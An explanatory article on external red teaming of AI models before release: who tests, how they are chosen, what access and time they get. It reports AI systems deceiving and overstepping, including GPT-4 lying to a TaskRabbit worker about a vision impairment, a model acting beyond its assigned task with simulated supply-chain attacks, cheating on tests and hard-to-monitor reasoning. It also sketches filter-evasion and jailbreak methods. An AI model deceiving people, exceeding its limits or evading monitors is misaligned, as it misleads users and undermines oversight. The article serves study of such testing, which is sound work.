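# External red teaming of AI systems before release, and why taking part is not an endorsement

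## What external red teaming is and who takes part

External red teaming is a structured search in which people from outside an AI company look for flaws, dangerous abilities and ways around safeguards in one of its models. They usually do this at the company's invitation and before the model's public release. The company gives these testers access to the model, and they try to make it misbehave. For example, they may try to coax instructions for a weapon out of it or find questions that it answers with confident falsehoods. The company can then fix the problems they found and consider the findings when deciding whether, when and in what form to release the model.

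Developers often name their testers when they release a model. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it thanked the outside experts who had tested the model and added that taking part was not an endorsement of its deployment plans or policies. How useful such a list is to readers depends on the testing behind it, which varies a great deal.

### Origins of the term

Red teaming is older than computers. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, traces it to the devil's advocates of the Roman Catholic Church, to wargames that tested military strategies, and to the "tiger teams" that checked the reliability of aerospace vehicles. The method later spread to computer security. A security red team thinks like an attacker and examines a whole organisation, including its staff, procedures and software. Penetration testers have the narrower job of finding weak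 points that an attacker could exploit in a particular target.

AI developers kept the name but mostly do something narrower. In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden described the practice as a "structured testing effort" that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often in cooperation with its developer. This mostly means prompting, in which a tester types a request, reads the reply, and adjusts the next request in response. Some of the security professionals Singh and colleagues interviewed object to the borrowed name. One described a red-teamer's job as telling a client that it needed a risk assessment, not attacking models. The objection is partly about wording, but the difference also matters in practice. Someone who prompts a model for a few hours has examined only the model, whereas a red team in the older sense might have looked into how a company makes decisions.

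Developers also use their own staff for red teaming. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Frontier Red Team, and Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes one of its members launching a thousand copies of an AI program with instructions to hack into simulated targets. Microsoft relied mainly on its own staff when it built GPT-4 into its Bing search engine. More than 20 specialists probed the bare model, and more than 50 later tested the Bing chatbot, with safeguards added, while it was still in development. Internal teams can start early, raise fewer concerns about trade secrets, and know what the developer expects a new model to be able to do. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for these reasons, internal teams generally make the first choice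 of what to test, and outsiders then refine or widen it.

The tester can also be a program. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines red teaming as using "people or AI" to explore a system's risks in a structured way. People write the prompts in manual testing, and a program writes them in automated testing. Google DeepMind had one language model write questions for another and used a scoring program to pick out the harmful replies. This produced about 500,000 questions that drew offensive answers. According to OpenAI in 2024, the weakness of such methods was a lack of variety, since automated attackers tended either to repeat known tricks or to invent new ones that failed. Developers therefore often combine manual and automated testing. For the image generator DALL·E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 produce many more prompts similar to those human testers had written.

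### What the testers are testing

A developer first trains a language model to predict text. It then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on chosen examples so that it follows instructions and declines certain requests. Along the way, the developer saves versions of the model, called snapshots. It also builds safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent harm. Some are part of the model, such as refusals learned in training. Others are separate from it, such as filters that block dangerous answers and monitoring that identifies suspicious accounts.

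Outside testers often see a different model, or different safeguards, from those the public receives at launch. OpenAI gave its GPT-4 experts early snapshots of the model, and later ones with safeguards still in development, according to *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. A flaw that a tester found might therefore be gone by launch, and the launch version might have flaws that no tester had a chance to find.

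Readers mostly learn about this work from the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a release to describe the model's risks, the tests and the safeguards. A recent example is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers topics from health advice to hacking and includes sections on what several outside organisations found. OpenAI published it on 3 September 2026 and revised it on three later dates that month. A system card is the developer's own account, even where it reports the work of others. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* complained of poor transparency, and there can be little detail about how a developer or its testers arrived at a result.

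### Four roles that readers confuse

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Auditors and evaluators differ greatly, and the phrase leaves out two other kinds of outsider.

Most of the people a developer thanks in a system card are invited experts, such as chemists, lawyers or disinformation specialists, who probe the model for some hours and write down what happened. They need not know much about AI. When OpenAI (2023) opened applications to its Red Teaming Network, it sought expertise in fields from anthropology to child safety, did not require experience with language models, and said members might contribute as few as five to ten hours a year. Other engagements are more intensive. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months in 2023 with biosecurity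 experts, whom it first taught to get around the model's refusals. In both cases, the experts report what they observed and the developer decides what to conclude from it.

Third-party evaluation is more like laboratory work. An outside organisation measures a model with prepared tests and a stated method, and the product is usually a score that someone can compare with the score of another model. Irregular, a security company, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting weaknesses in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, where OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. Gray Swan, which builds automated attack tools, ran 1,810 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the model would read. Given 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated a success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against the older model. (The second example also shows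 that external testing need not be manual.)

An external evaluator can be largely independent of the developer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures whether models could help someone cause a biological catastrophe, chooses its own methods, keeps some of its test questions secret from everyone, and accepts no funding that depends on its results. When it judges publication appropriate, it publishes its own report alongside the developer's to keep its findings from being taken out of context. Even so, SecureBio only measures and interprets the results, and does not certify that the developer should release the model.

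An audit comes closer to that, because an auditor assesses something against stated criteria and gives a formal opinion, and is answerable for it in the way an accountant is for an opinion on a company's books. OpenAI distinguished audits from red teaming when it set up its red teaming network, which it presented as a complement to "externally specified governance practices, such as third party audits". So far, few assessments of frontier AI are audits in this sense. Evaluators told NPR that no common standards govern how they work with developers or what their reports must contain, and without agreed criteria an auditor has no firm basis for an opinion. Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company, widens access but does not by itself supply the criteria.

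Independent researchers test the model after release without an invitation, as any customer could. Their role descends from the hackers of the 1990s who published flaws in commercial software to press companies into fixing them. Singh and colleagues recount that firms such as Google and Facebook made it standard practice to pay strangers who reported bugs only in the early 2010s. Independent researchers have an advantage over the other outsiders because only the released product has every safeguard in place, including the enforcement of rules against abusive accounts. But by then the developer has already made its release decision, so a finding can at most prompt a repair or a withdrawal.

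One organisation can fill more than one of these roles, so readers can't tell from its name alone which kind of work it did on a given model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for example, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, and later red-teamed the released system and found new vulnerabilities, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025).

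### From DALL·E 2 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI says it began using external red teaming for major releases with DALL·E 2, an image generator that outside experts tested in early 2022. For a larger exercise on GPT-4, it began recruiting researchers and professionals in August 2022, in fields including fairness, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. The Frontier Model Forum puts their number at 41, while OpenAI has said more than 50. Neither explains the difference.

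One group that tested GPT-4 did something closer to third-party evaluation. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should be developing such tests. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she founded a project inside the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, and the project became a separate organisation, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), in December 2023. The project tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found that it probably could not yet.

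The practice took a more regular form in 2023. In July, OpenAI and other leading developers jointly committed to investing further in red teaming. In September, OpenAI opened its standing network so that it wouldn't need to assemble a new group before each major release. Governments began testing models soon afterwards. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, test new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that November, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*.

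By late 2026, a few organisations appear repeatedly as external testers. METR studies what models can do on their own, and SecureBio covers biology. Apollo Research, a British organisation, looks for deceptive behaviour, among other things. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI test models for their governments. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimated to NPR that the whole field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. The testing remains largely voluntary. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it. The US government's review of GPT-6 Astra before release depended on OpenAI's consent, and lasted 30 days according to AInauten, an AI news site.

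### Why developers invite outsiders

Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, give four purposes for external red teaming. The first is to discover new risks. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice, which nobody had intended. The second is to stress-test safeguards. Testers of the DALL·E systems got past the block on sexual images by using "visual synonyms", descriptions of things that look like what the filter forbids, and OpenAI strengthened the block before release. The third is to bring in knowledge that a developer may lack. For example, scientists judged how well OpenAI's o1 models could design biological experiments. The fourth is to have experts with no stake in the product assess its risks independently, which they argue strengthens trust in the results by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest.

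Unlike the first three purposes, the fourth depends on other people knowing that the testing took place. OpenAI wants the involvement of outsiders to increase public trust, but it has also told the public that their involvement is not an endorsement. These positions are compatible as long as readers trust the findings more without assuming that the outsiders approved the release. A list of names in a system card does not explain that distinction.

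Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the UK institute found the model taking actions outside its assigned task in a minority of cases, even when the task's limits were explicit. These actions included simulated attacks on software supply chains. OpenAI released the model, and a reader who knew only that the institute had tested it could easily have taken the institute's involvement as reassurance.

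## Choosing the risks to test and the people to test them

Before outside testing begins, the model's developer decides which risks to test for and who will test for them. Both choices limit what the testing can find. A group without medical experts may miss a subtly wrong dose, and a tester whose instructions cover only cyberattacks has little reason to report that the model flatters its users.

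### Deciding what to test

Developers set priorities through threat modelling, which means working out whom a system could harm, who or what would cause the harm, and how. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's staff consider where they expect new abilities based on early tests, which subjects have caused content-policy problems before, and how people are likely to use the product. Ideally, they then attach questions or a hypothesis to each area, so that testers know what to look for and why.

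Some threat models describe an attack from start to finish. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) rated the safety policies of twelve AI companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and gave Meta the top score for threat modeling. In one of Meta's scenarios, AI carries out every step of breaking into a large company's network, even though the company keeps its software up to date and requires more than a password to log in. Meta gives examples of abilities that would make such an attack possible, and testers can check a model for each one.

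OpenAI's published table is less detailed but broader, with sample questions for 16 areas. Four of them appear below in shortened form. The last column, which is not from OpenAI, gives an example of what a tester might do with the question.

| Area | OpenAI's question, shortened | What a tester might try |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Does the model change the speed, cost or expertise involved in attacking or defending a system? | Ask for a phishing email aimed at one particular employee, and estimate how much work it saved |
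| Medicine | Where do the model's limits create risk, and is it overconfident or inventing citations? | Ask about cases from the tester's own practice, and look up every reference |
| Tool use | Where does access to browsing, payments or code add risk? | Give the model a dummy bank account and a vague errand, and see what it buys |
| Violence and self-harm | Does the model refuse to support violence or enable self-harm? | Repeat a refused request as a scene in a novel |

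Answering the cybersecurity question requires a comparison, so the tester must know how hard the job is without the model. An experienced security specialist can judge that, but most people can't. Almost anyone, though, can see whether a model has refused to encourage violence. The choice of risks therefore largely determines whom the developer needs to recruit. OpenAI then expects those people to help rewrite the questions.

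Priorities differ between products. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave high priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL·E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and how the system portrayed different groups of people. CyberScoop reports that GPT-5's testers concentrated on topics including the planning of violent attacks, bioweapons, prompts that reliably defeat the safeguards (jailbreaks), and malicious instructions that hijack the model (prompt injections).

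OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes a repeated process in which the company guessed which areas were most dangerous, had people test them, adjusted the list, and tested again as it added safeguards. It based its guesses partly on harms already seen in language models and partly on fields that were drawing more interest from users. These are sensible places to start, but they favour risks that somebody has already noticed.

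Sometimes a developer gives an area more attention only after release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The resulting update came in October 2025, about two months after GPT-5's launch, and OpenAI says it cut undesirable responses by 65 to 80%. OpenAI had acknowledged at launch that it still needed better ways to measure this behaviour. The experts were helping to improve the model rather than attack it, but their number suggests how much expertise a single area can use.

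### Four ways to recruit testers

The simplest way to recruit testers is to invite them personally, as OpenAI did with researchers and professionals for GPT-4. A developer can directly approach someone with rare knowledge, such as expertise in nuclear weapons, and only a few people learn about the unreleased model. But the developer can invite only people it knows of or can find, and readers of the system card cannot tell whom it passed over.

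A standing network lets a developer search more widely for testers. OpenAI opened its Red Teaming Network in September 2023 and let anyone apply until 1 December. The company looked for demonstrated expertise in a relevant field, enthusiasm for AI safety, fluency in more than one language, and no conflicts of interest. It also wanted people from many countries and from groups the field had tended to leave out. It paid members for their time on projects, which could be as little as five to ten hours a year, and required confidentiality.

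OpenAI picks members of its network for each project according to fit, and it told applicants not to expect to test every new model. A member may therefore never have tested a given model, or any model. The arrangement does let OpenAI assemble a varied group quickly, and the company promised to favour new perspectives in later rounds. By the time of GPT-4o in 2024, it was working with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages, according to its entry in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

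OpenAI has also tried recruiting researchers who bring their own ideas. Its *Early access for safety testing* invited them to apply for early use of the company's next models, either to build new tests or to demonstrate, under controlled conditions, a severe harm that existing tools could not cause. Applications closed in January 2025. OpenAI said the scheme supplemented its formal testing and red teaming.

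For some risks, a developer turns to a specialist organisation. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had worked with METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, and the US and British government institutes. Such organisations bring their own methods and can run the same test on the next model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three prepared sets of hacking tasks, one of which produced the comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol given earlier. A panel of individual experts could hardly make such a comparison from a few hours of conversation with each model.

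Even specialists can lack the equipment to run a test. OpenAI retrained its gpt-oss models to be more harmful so that it could measure how dangerous they might become in the wrong hands, and few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment to do that. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks instead of running the test themselves, and changed the retraining procedure in response.

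Complicated tests can also go wrong. Irregular once ran hacking exercises that it meant to keep off the internet, but a configuration mistake let the models reach it, as OpenAI later disclosed. A developer that brings in a specialist may also still choose the questions. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the British institute's experts found a jailbreak that worked on all of the test's malicious requests, which OpenAI had supplied.

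Open competitions reach people the developer would not have thought to invite. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, which are "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download and run them. The same day, it launched a red teaming challenge for the smaller model on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, with a prize pool of $500,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Teams of up to five people had 21 days to enter. A panel from OpenAI and other research laboratories would choose ten winners, who would each receive $50,000, Turkmenportal reported.

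The challenge drew more than 5,900 participants and over 600 ranked entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). The research centre's Shuo Chen finished in the top 20 with a team studying ways around safeguards that rely on a model's reasoning.

Some evidence suggests that amateurs can do well in red-teaming contests. Learn Prompting, which runs the HackAPrompt competition, says half the winners of its first edition had no experience in AI, security or red teaming. But it published that figure while recruiting for another contest, and it doesn't say how many beginners entered and found nothing.

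An open contest also needs a model that the developer is willing to give to strangers. The gpt-oss models were already public, so OpenAI risked no secrets by letting thousands of people attack one. But this also meant that the results came too late to affect the release, and OpenAI could not take back copies that people had downloaded.

Anyone could enter, but OpenAI chose the subject. It asked for new kinds of flaw, such as a model that deceives its user, deliberately performs badly on a test, or leaks data through the tools it operates. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, points out that the contest put much less emphasis on familiar problems such as child abuse imagery, misinformation and unhealthy attachments to chatbots. She worries that dramatic, hypothetical threats draw attention away from harms that people already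 suffer. A prize for novelty could make sense if other testing covers the known problems, but Weedon notes that it was unclear which problems OpenAI counted as known, or what it had done about them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) invited a list of trusted testers and considered applications from others, since a fully public biology contest could spread dangerous knowledge. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that could make the model answer all five of its biology safety questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had used ten questions and also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several different prompts. In 2026, smaller awards for partial success were at OpenAI's discretion. Those rules encourage people to look for one prompt that works on every question and give them less reason to report one that works on only two of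 the five.

### How the choice of testers shapes the findings

GPT-4 is the best-documented example, because OpenAI was frank about the weaknesses of its own selection. Its more than 50 experts came mainly from these fields:

- fairness, AI alignment, disinformation, and the enforcement of safety rules at technology companies
- chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity
- economics, law, education, healthcare and human-computer interaction

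OpenAI chose people for their research or experience in these areas. It acknowledged that this favoured people with advanced degrees or careers in industry, and that most of them had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the US, Canada and the UK. It thought the selection had probably affected how testers interpreted risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also thought its way of finding people favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worry about.

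This can happen in several ways. Testers write prompts about situations they know. A lawyer in Toronto will probably ask about Canadian or American law, and may never find out that the model invents statutes for Kenya. Testers also decide what counts as a bad answer, and a reply about religion that seems neutral in London may be inflammatory somewhere else. They write mostly in languages they speak well, so people who don't know Bengali will miss a safeguard that fails only in that language. The system card doesn't report any of these failures, but they are examples of what a group like GPT-4's would be poorly placed to notice.

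The choice of testers can matter after the testing ends, because OpenAI turns some of their discoveries into permanent automated tests. GPT-4's testers found that the model could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which turns ordinary text into strings of letters, digits and symbols. OpenAI then built further tests of whether one model could disguise a message for another to read. If no tester had tried this, OpenAI might not have looked into it at that stage. Later, the varied voices and accents of GPT-4o's testers helped OpenAI build tests of how well the model handled different speakers.

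Even so, a varied group isn't necessarily representative. A little over 100 people covered 45 languages, so some languages probably depended on one or two speakers. It is also hard to find testers with every kind of knowledge a question needs, such as someone who can judge a virology protocol and also write fluent Bengali.

### What testers gain from early access

Testers often have their own interests in the models they examine. A researcher who sees a model before everyone else can start a paper sooner, and a company can start designing a product around the model. Ahmad and colleagues call this problem "picking early winners" and say it needs addressing, but they don't propose a remedy.

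OpenAI asked that members of its network have no conflicts of interest, but its call for applications didn't explain what counts as a conflict. A strict reading would exclude much of the expertise that OpenAI wants, since the people who know most about attacking AI systems often study them or sell protection for them.

The release of GPT-6 Astra shows why the problem is hard to avoid. The version OpenAI released broadly can review and repair code but refuses to write working demonstrations of an attack. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave stronger access to a small group of testers, with a wider programme for defenders to follow. This caution makes sense because the model could help criminals as much as defenders, but it also lets a security firm in the first group learn to use the model's full abilities while its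 competitors wait.

People other than red teamers also get early access. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions nearly 200 early-access partners who gave feedback on real uses of the model, separately from the red teaming. For GPT-5.6, the US government asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI told the government who they were. Such disclosure lets an authority see who benefits from early access, but it doesn't help a competitor that wasn't invited.

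Testers of a model that is already public get no head start, but they still gain prestige from a good result. Holistic AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, was among the ten winners of the gpt-oss challenge and promoted its own product when it announced the result. This shows that association with a developer's testing has commercial value for the tester as well as the developer, though it doesn't make Holistic AI's findings wrong.

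### What developers promise, and whom they use

Each developer still largely decides whether outsiders get to search for risks that nobody has listed. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of these against 65 criteria. One criterion is whether the company commits to having third parties look for unknown risks through open-ended red teaming. Amazon scored 10%, the mark for a bare mention, and the other eleven companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, scored zero. The companies did little better on committing to the same kind of search with their own staff. Amazon, Nvidia and the Emirati company G42 scored 10%, and the rest scored zero.

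These scores measure what companies have committed to in writing, which can differ greatly from what they do. OpenAI got a zero although it has given outsiders open-ended instructions for years. Stelling and colleagues left out system cards and research papers because these may record something a company did once and need not repeat. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper but got no credit for it.

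The distinction may become legally important. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A developer that has never included outside testing in its framework can stop the testing without breaking a commitment made there.

The three companies differ more on whether outsiders should check their threat models. On that criterion, Anthropic scored 50%, OpenAI 25% and Google DeepMind zero. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

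OpenAI has combined all the routes for its recent models. GPT-5's red teaming involved more than 400 outside testers and experts and over 9,000 hours of work, or roughly 22 hours each. Biology specialists also wrote their own scenarios for GPT-5 and scored how much its advice would help a novice compared with an expert. The GPT-5.5 system card highlights narrower red teaming, aimed at advanced cybersecurity and biology. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI brought in the British institute to examine the model's alignment and how easily others could monitor it, while Apollo Research checked whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests. For Astra, OpenAI used attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its online attack arenas earlier in 2026.

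Anthropic draws on some of the same outsiders, including the British institute, which tested both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch. Anthropic has also recruited specialists directly, such as the biosecurity experts it trained in 2023. Google DeepMind's framework covers an unusually wide range of known dangers, including manipulation of people and the automation of AI research. But it doesn't commit the company to using outsiders to look for unlisted risks or check its threat models, so it gives little indication of whom Google will recruit to test its next model.

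When several developers rely on the same organisation, readers can compare their models more easily. But a risk the organisation overlooks may go unnoticed at all of those developers.

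## Which version of the model testers see, and for how long

After recruiting testers, a developer decides which version of the model to give them, what they may do with it, and how long they can have it. GPT-4 shows how much the version can matter. When a user posing as a gun rights forum asked where to find unlicensed guns, an early snapshot pointed to a website, while the launch version declined. But the launch version still helped reword an antisemitic statement so that Twitter wouldn't remove it. OpenAI picked these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often either version failed.

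### Four kinds of access

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access, according to which safeguards are in place and whether the model is already public.

| Version | What testers can learn | What testers can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, no safeguards | Early signs of new abilities, and the risks that safeguards will have to address | Abilities that appear only after further training, and how safe the finished product will be |
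| Unreleased, partial safeguards | Whether trained refusals hold up, and what further training has added to the model's abilities | Weaknesses in filters that the developer hasn't built yet |
| Unreleased, full safeguards | Whether refusals and filters work together | Differences from the launch version, such as the lack of action against abusive accounts |
| Released product | How the whole system behaves for its users, including any connected tools | The chance to report a problem before users meet it |

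A model without safeguards may have been trained only to predict text, which makes it hard to use, so testers may underestimate it. Or it may be what Anthropic calls a "helpful-only" model, which also follows instructions. A helpful-only model is much better for measuring dangerous abilities, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done what the tester asked. For this reason, OpenAI trained a research version of GPT-4o that answered risky biology questions directly. OpenAI compared how well people did with this version, with the ordinary model, and with the internet alone.

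Testers of the released product, by contrast, can learn a lot about its safeguards but rather little about what the model could do without them. Anthropic sells its strongest recent models in two forms: Fable, which anyone can use, and Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is for vetted organisations. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some testers also held back their private test questions because Anthropic would keep all prompts for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Anthropic still diverts requests, with an older model answering when Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology.

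### What testers may do with the model

Two testers with the same snapshot can have very different access. One may be allowed to fine-tune the model, which could remove its refusals or make it better at a particular task. Fine-tuning access matters most if the developer is worried about theft, because a thief with a copy of the model could fine-tune it too.

Testers also differ in whether they can read the model's reasoning. Recent models write out their thinking before they answer, and testers who see only the answer may not know how the model reached it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI program to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review revealed many cases of cheating on tests and helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose.

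That method depends on the reasoning being an accurate record, which is becoming less certain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the model as one of the most capable the company had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Testers can also find risks by connecting a model to tools that they would not find through conversation alone. One of GPT-4's testers connected it to a literature search, a chemical database, a program for planning syntheses and another that checked whether a compound was for sale. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the tester used this system to find similar chemicals available to buy, then ordered one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI couldn't tell whether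 the supplier had recognised the tester as a university researcher or made a mistake.

The way testers reach the model affects how much they can try. OpenAI has given some of them an ordinary chat window, which suits exploration and shows what a customer would see. It has given others a tool that displays several answers side by side. An API lets testers' own software send requests to the model, so they can run a test thousands of times. It would have been very hard for Gray Swan to make its 1,810 attacks on GPT-6 Astra by typing each one into a chat window. A limit on the number of requests can remove much of the API's advantage.

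### The Alignment Research Center's test of GPT-4

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began, tested whether GPT-4 could survive and spread without human help. It built a simple program that let the model run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. ARC then examined whether this program, given a rented server, a little money and an account with a language model service, could earn more money, copy itself and make itself harder to shut down.

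ARC broke the problem into smaller tasks. These included tricking a particular person with a phishing message, setting up an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding traces of activity on the current server. In the best-known task, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model, which ARC had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should invent an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

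Despite that success, ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at the full task of copying itself and gathering resources. But OpenAI had given ARC several early versions of the model, not the one it released. The released version could take in more text at once and was sometimes better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. ARC was also not allowed to fine-tune the model, and OpenAI noted that training it for the task could have changed the result.

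OpenAI said that ARC still needed to repeat the experiments on the launch version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge that version reliably. So when GPT-4 came out, the best outside evidence on this risk was a preliminary result from weaker models.

If an early snapshot had managed to copy itself, OpenAI would have had good reason to worry about a more capable successor, but the snapshot's failure is much less informative. Later versions aren't always stronger, however. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so a reassuring result would probably have applied to the released version too.

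### GPT-4o's four phases

For GPT-4o, OpenAI gave testers a closer look at the finished product. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes four phases of testing, from early March to late June 2024.

In the first phase, 10 testers worked with early snapshots that accepted and produced both speech and text, and they could make only one request per conversation. In the second, 30 testers had snapshots that included early safeguards and also accepted images, and they could hold longer conversations. In the third, 65 testers had a model that included better safeguards and could also produce images. Testers in these three phases used one of OpenAI's internal tools.

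The fourth phase also had 65 testers, but they used near-final versions through the voice mode of the iPhone app. They could talk to the model in real time and show it video, much as a customer would. The four groups add up to 170, while OpenAI reports "more than 100" testers, so some people probably took part in more than one phase.

Phased testing lets a developer fix a problem and then have testers check the fix. An early version of GPT-4o correctly refused to identify a speaker from their voice 83% of the time, and the deployed version did so 98% of the time. OpenAI also added a separate program that checked the model's audio output and stopped it if the voice was not an approved one. People who took part only in the first phase would have seen neither improvement, but a bare list of GPT-4o testers wouldn't distinguish them from someone who had spent June testing the app.

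Even this programme didn't cover everything before release. OpenAI launched GPT-4o's text features in May, and METR and Apollo Research did their assessments afterwards, too late to affect that launch. METR ran the model on 86 long tasks and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo thought it unlikely that the model could scheme against its overseers with catastrophic results. Testing of the API version was still going on when OpenAI published the system card in August.

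### How many days testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models for other organisations said they had "just days" for work that had once taken months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some had less than a week, and quotes a tester who called this "reckless". Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company was balancing speed and thoroughness well.

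Public evidence supports part of the story. METR, an outside tester, said it had evaluated o3, the model at the centre of the reports, "in a relatively short time". TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had used only simple scaffolds, the programs that let a model use tools and work through long tasks, and thought more effort would probably have produced higher scores.

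The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker. Press accounts such as The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compare a few days of testing for o3 with six months for GPT-4. But OpenAI describes those six months as also including safety research, risk assessment and repeated improvement of the model, so each outside tester may not have had the model for the full six months. OpenAI started recruiting experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before launch, so some of them may have had far longer than o3's testers, but these figures aren't enough to calculate how much testing time was cut.

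Most of the later figures come from METR, which reported its access in *METR’s GPT-4.5 pre-deployment evaluations* and when it described its work on GPT-5. Anthropic published METR's account of testing Mythos 5.1. The table also includes the US government's review of GPT-6 Astra, mentioned earlier.

| Model | Outside tester | Time | Known details of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | From one week before release | An earlier snapshot |
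| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | From four weeks before release | The model's reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist |
| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days | API access with visible reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | US government | 30 days | Access before release, with OpenAI's consent |

METR could use Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, while "four weeks before release" is only when its access to GPT-5 began, so these figures don't all measure the same thing. Still, testing time has not shrunk steadily since the reports of April 2025. METR got GPT-5 four months later, with considerably more time before release than it had for GPT-4.5.

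The number of days also doesn't show how much of an assessment rested on testing. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It used its ten days of access to run a few tests of its own, and called the whole assessment preliminary. In one test, the model had to do open-ended research and write a report, and its work was still below expert level. In another, it had to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget, and its performance was impressive. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate AI research projects lasting several weeks. It could not have reached that conclusion in ten days without the information Anthropic supplied.

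METR (2026) gives more detail about its access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 than about its schedule. OpenAI provided the final snapshot, a "railfree" version without the usual restrictions, the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up its coding software for outside assessors. This was a clear improvement on ARC's access to GPT-4, which never included the final version. METR doesn't list permission to fine-tune, however. The railfree version partly makes up for that, because testers don't have to train the refusals away, but it doesn't show how much better the model could become at a dangerous task with further training.

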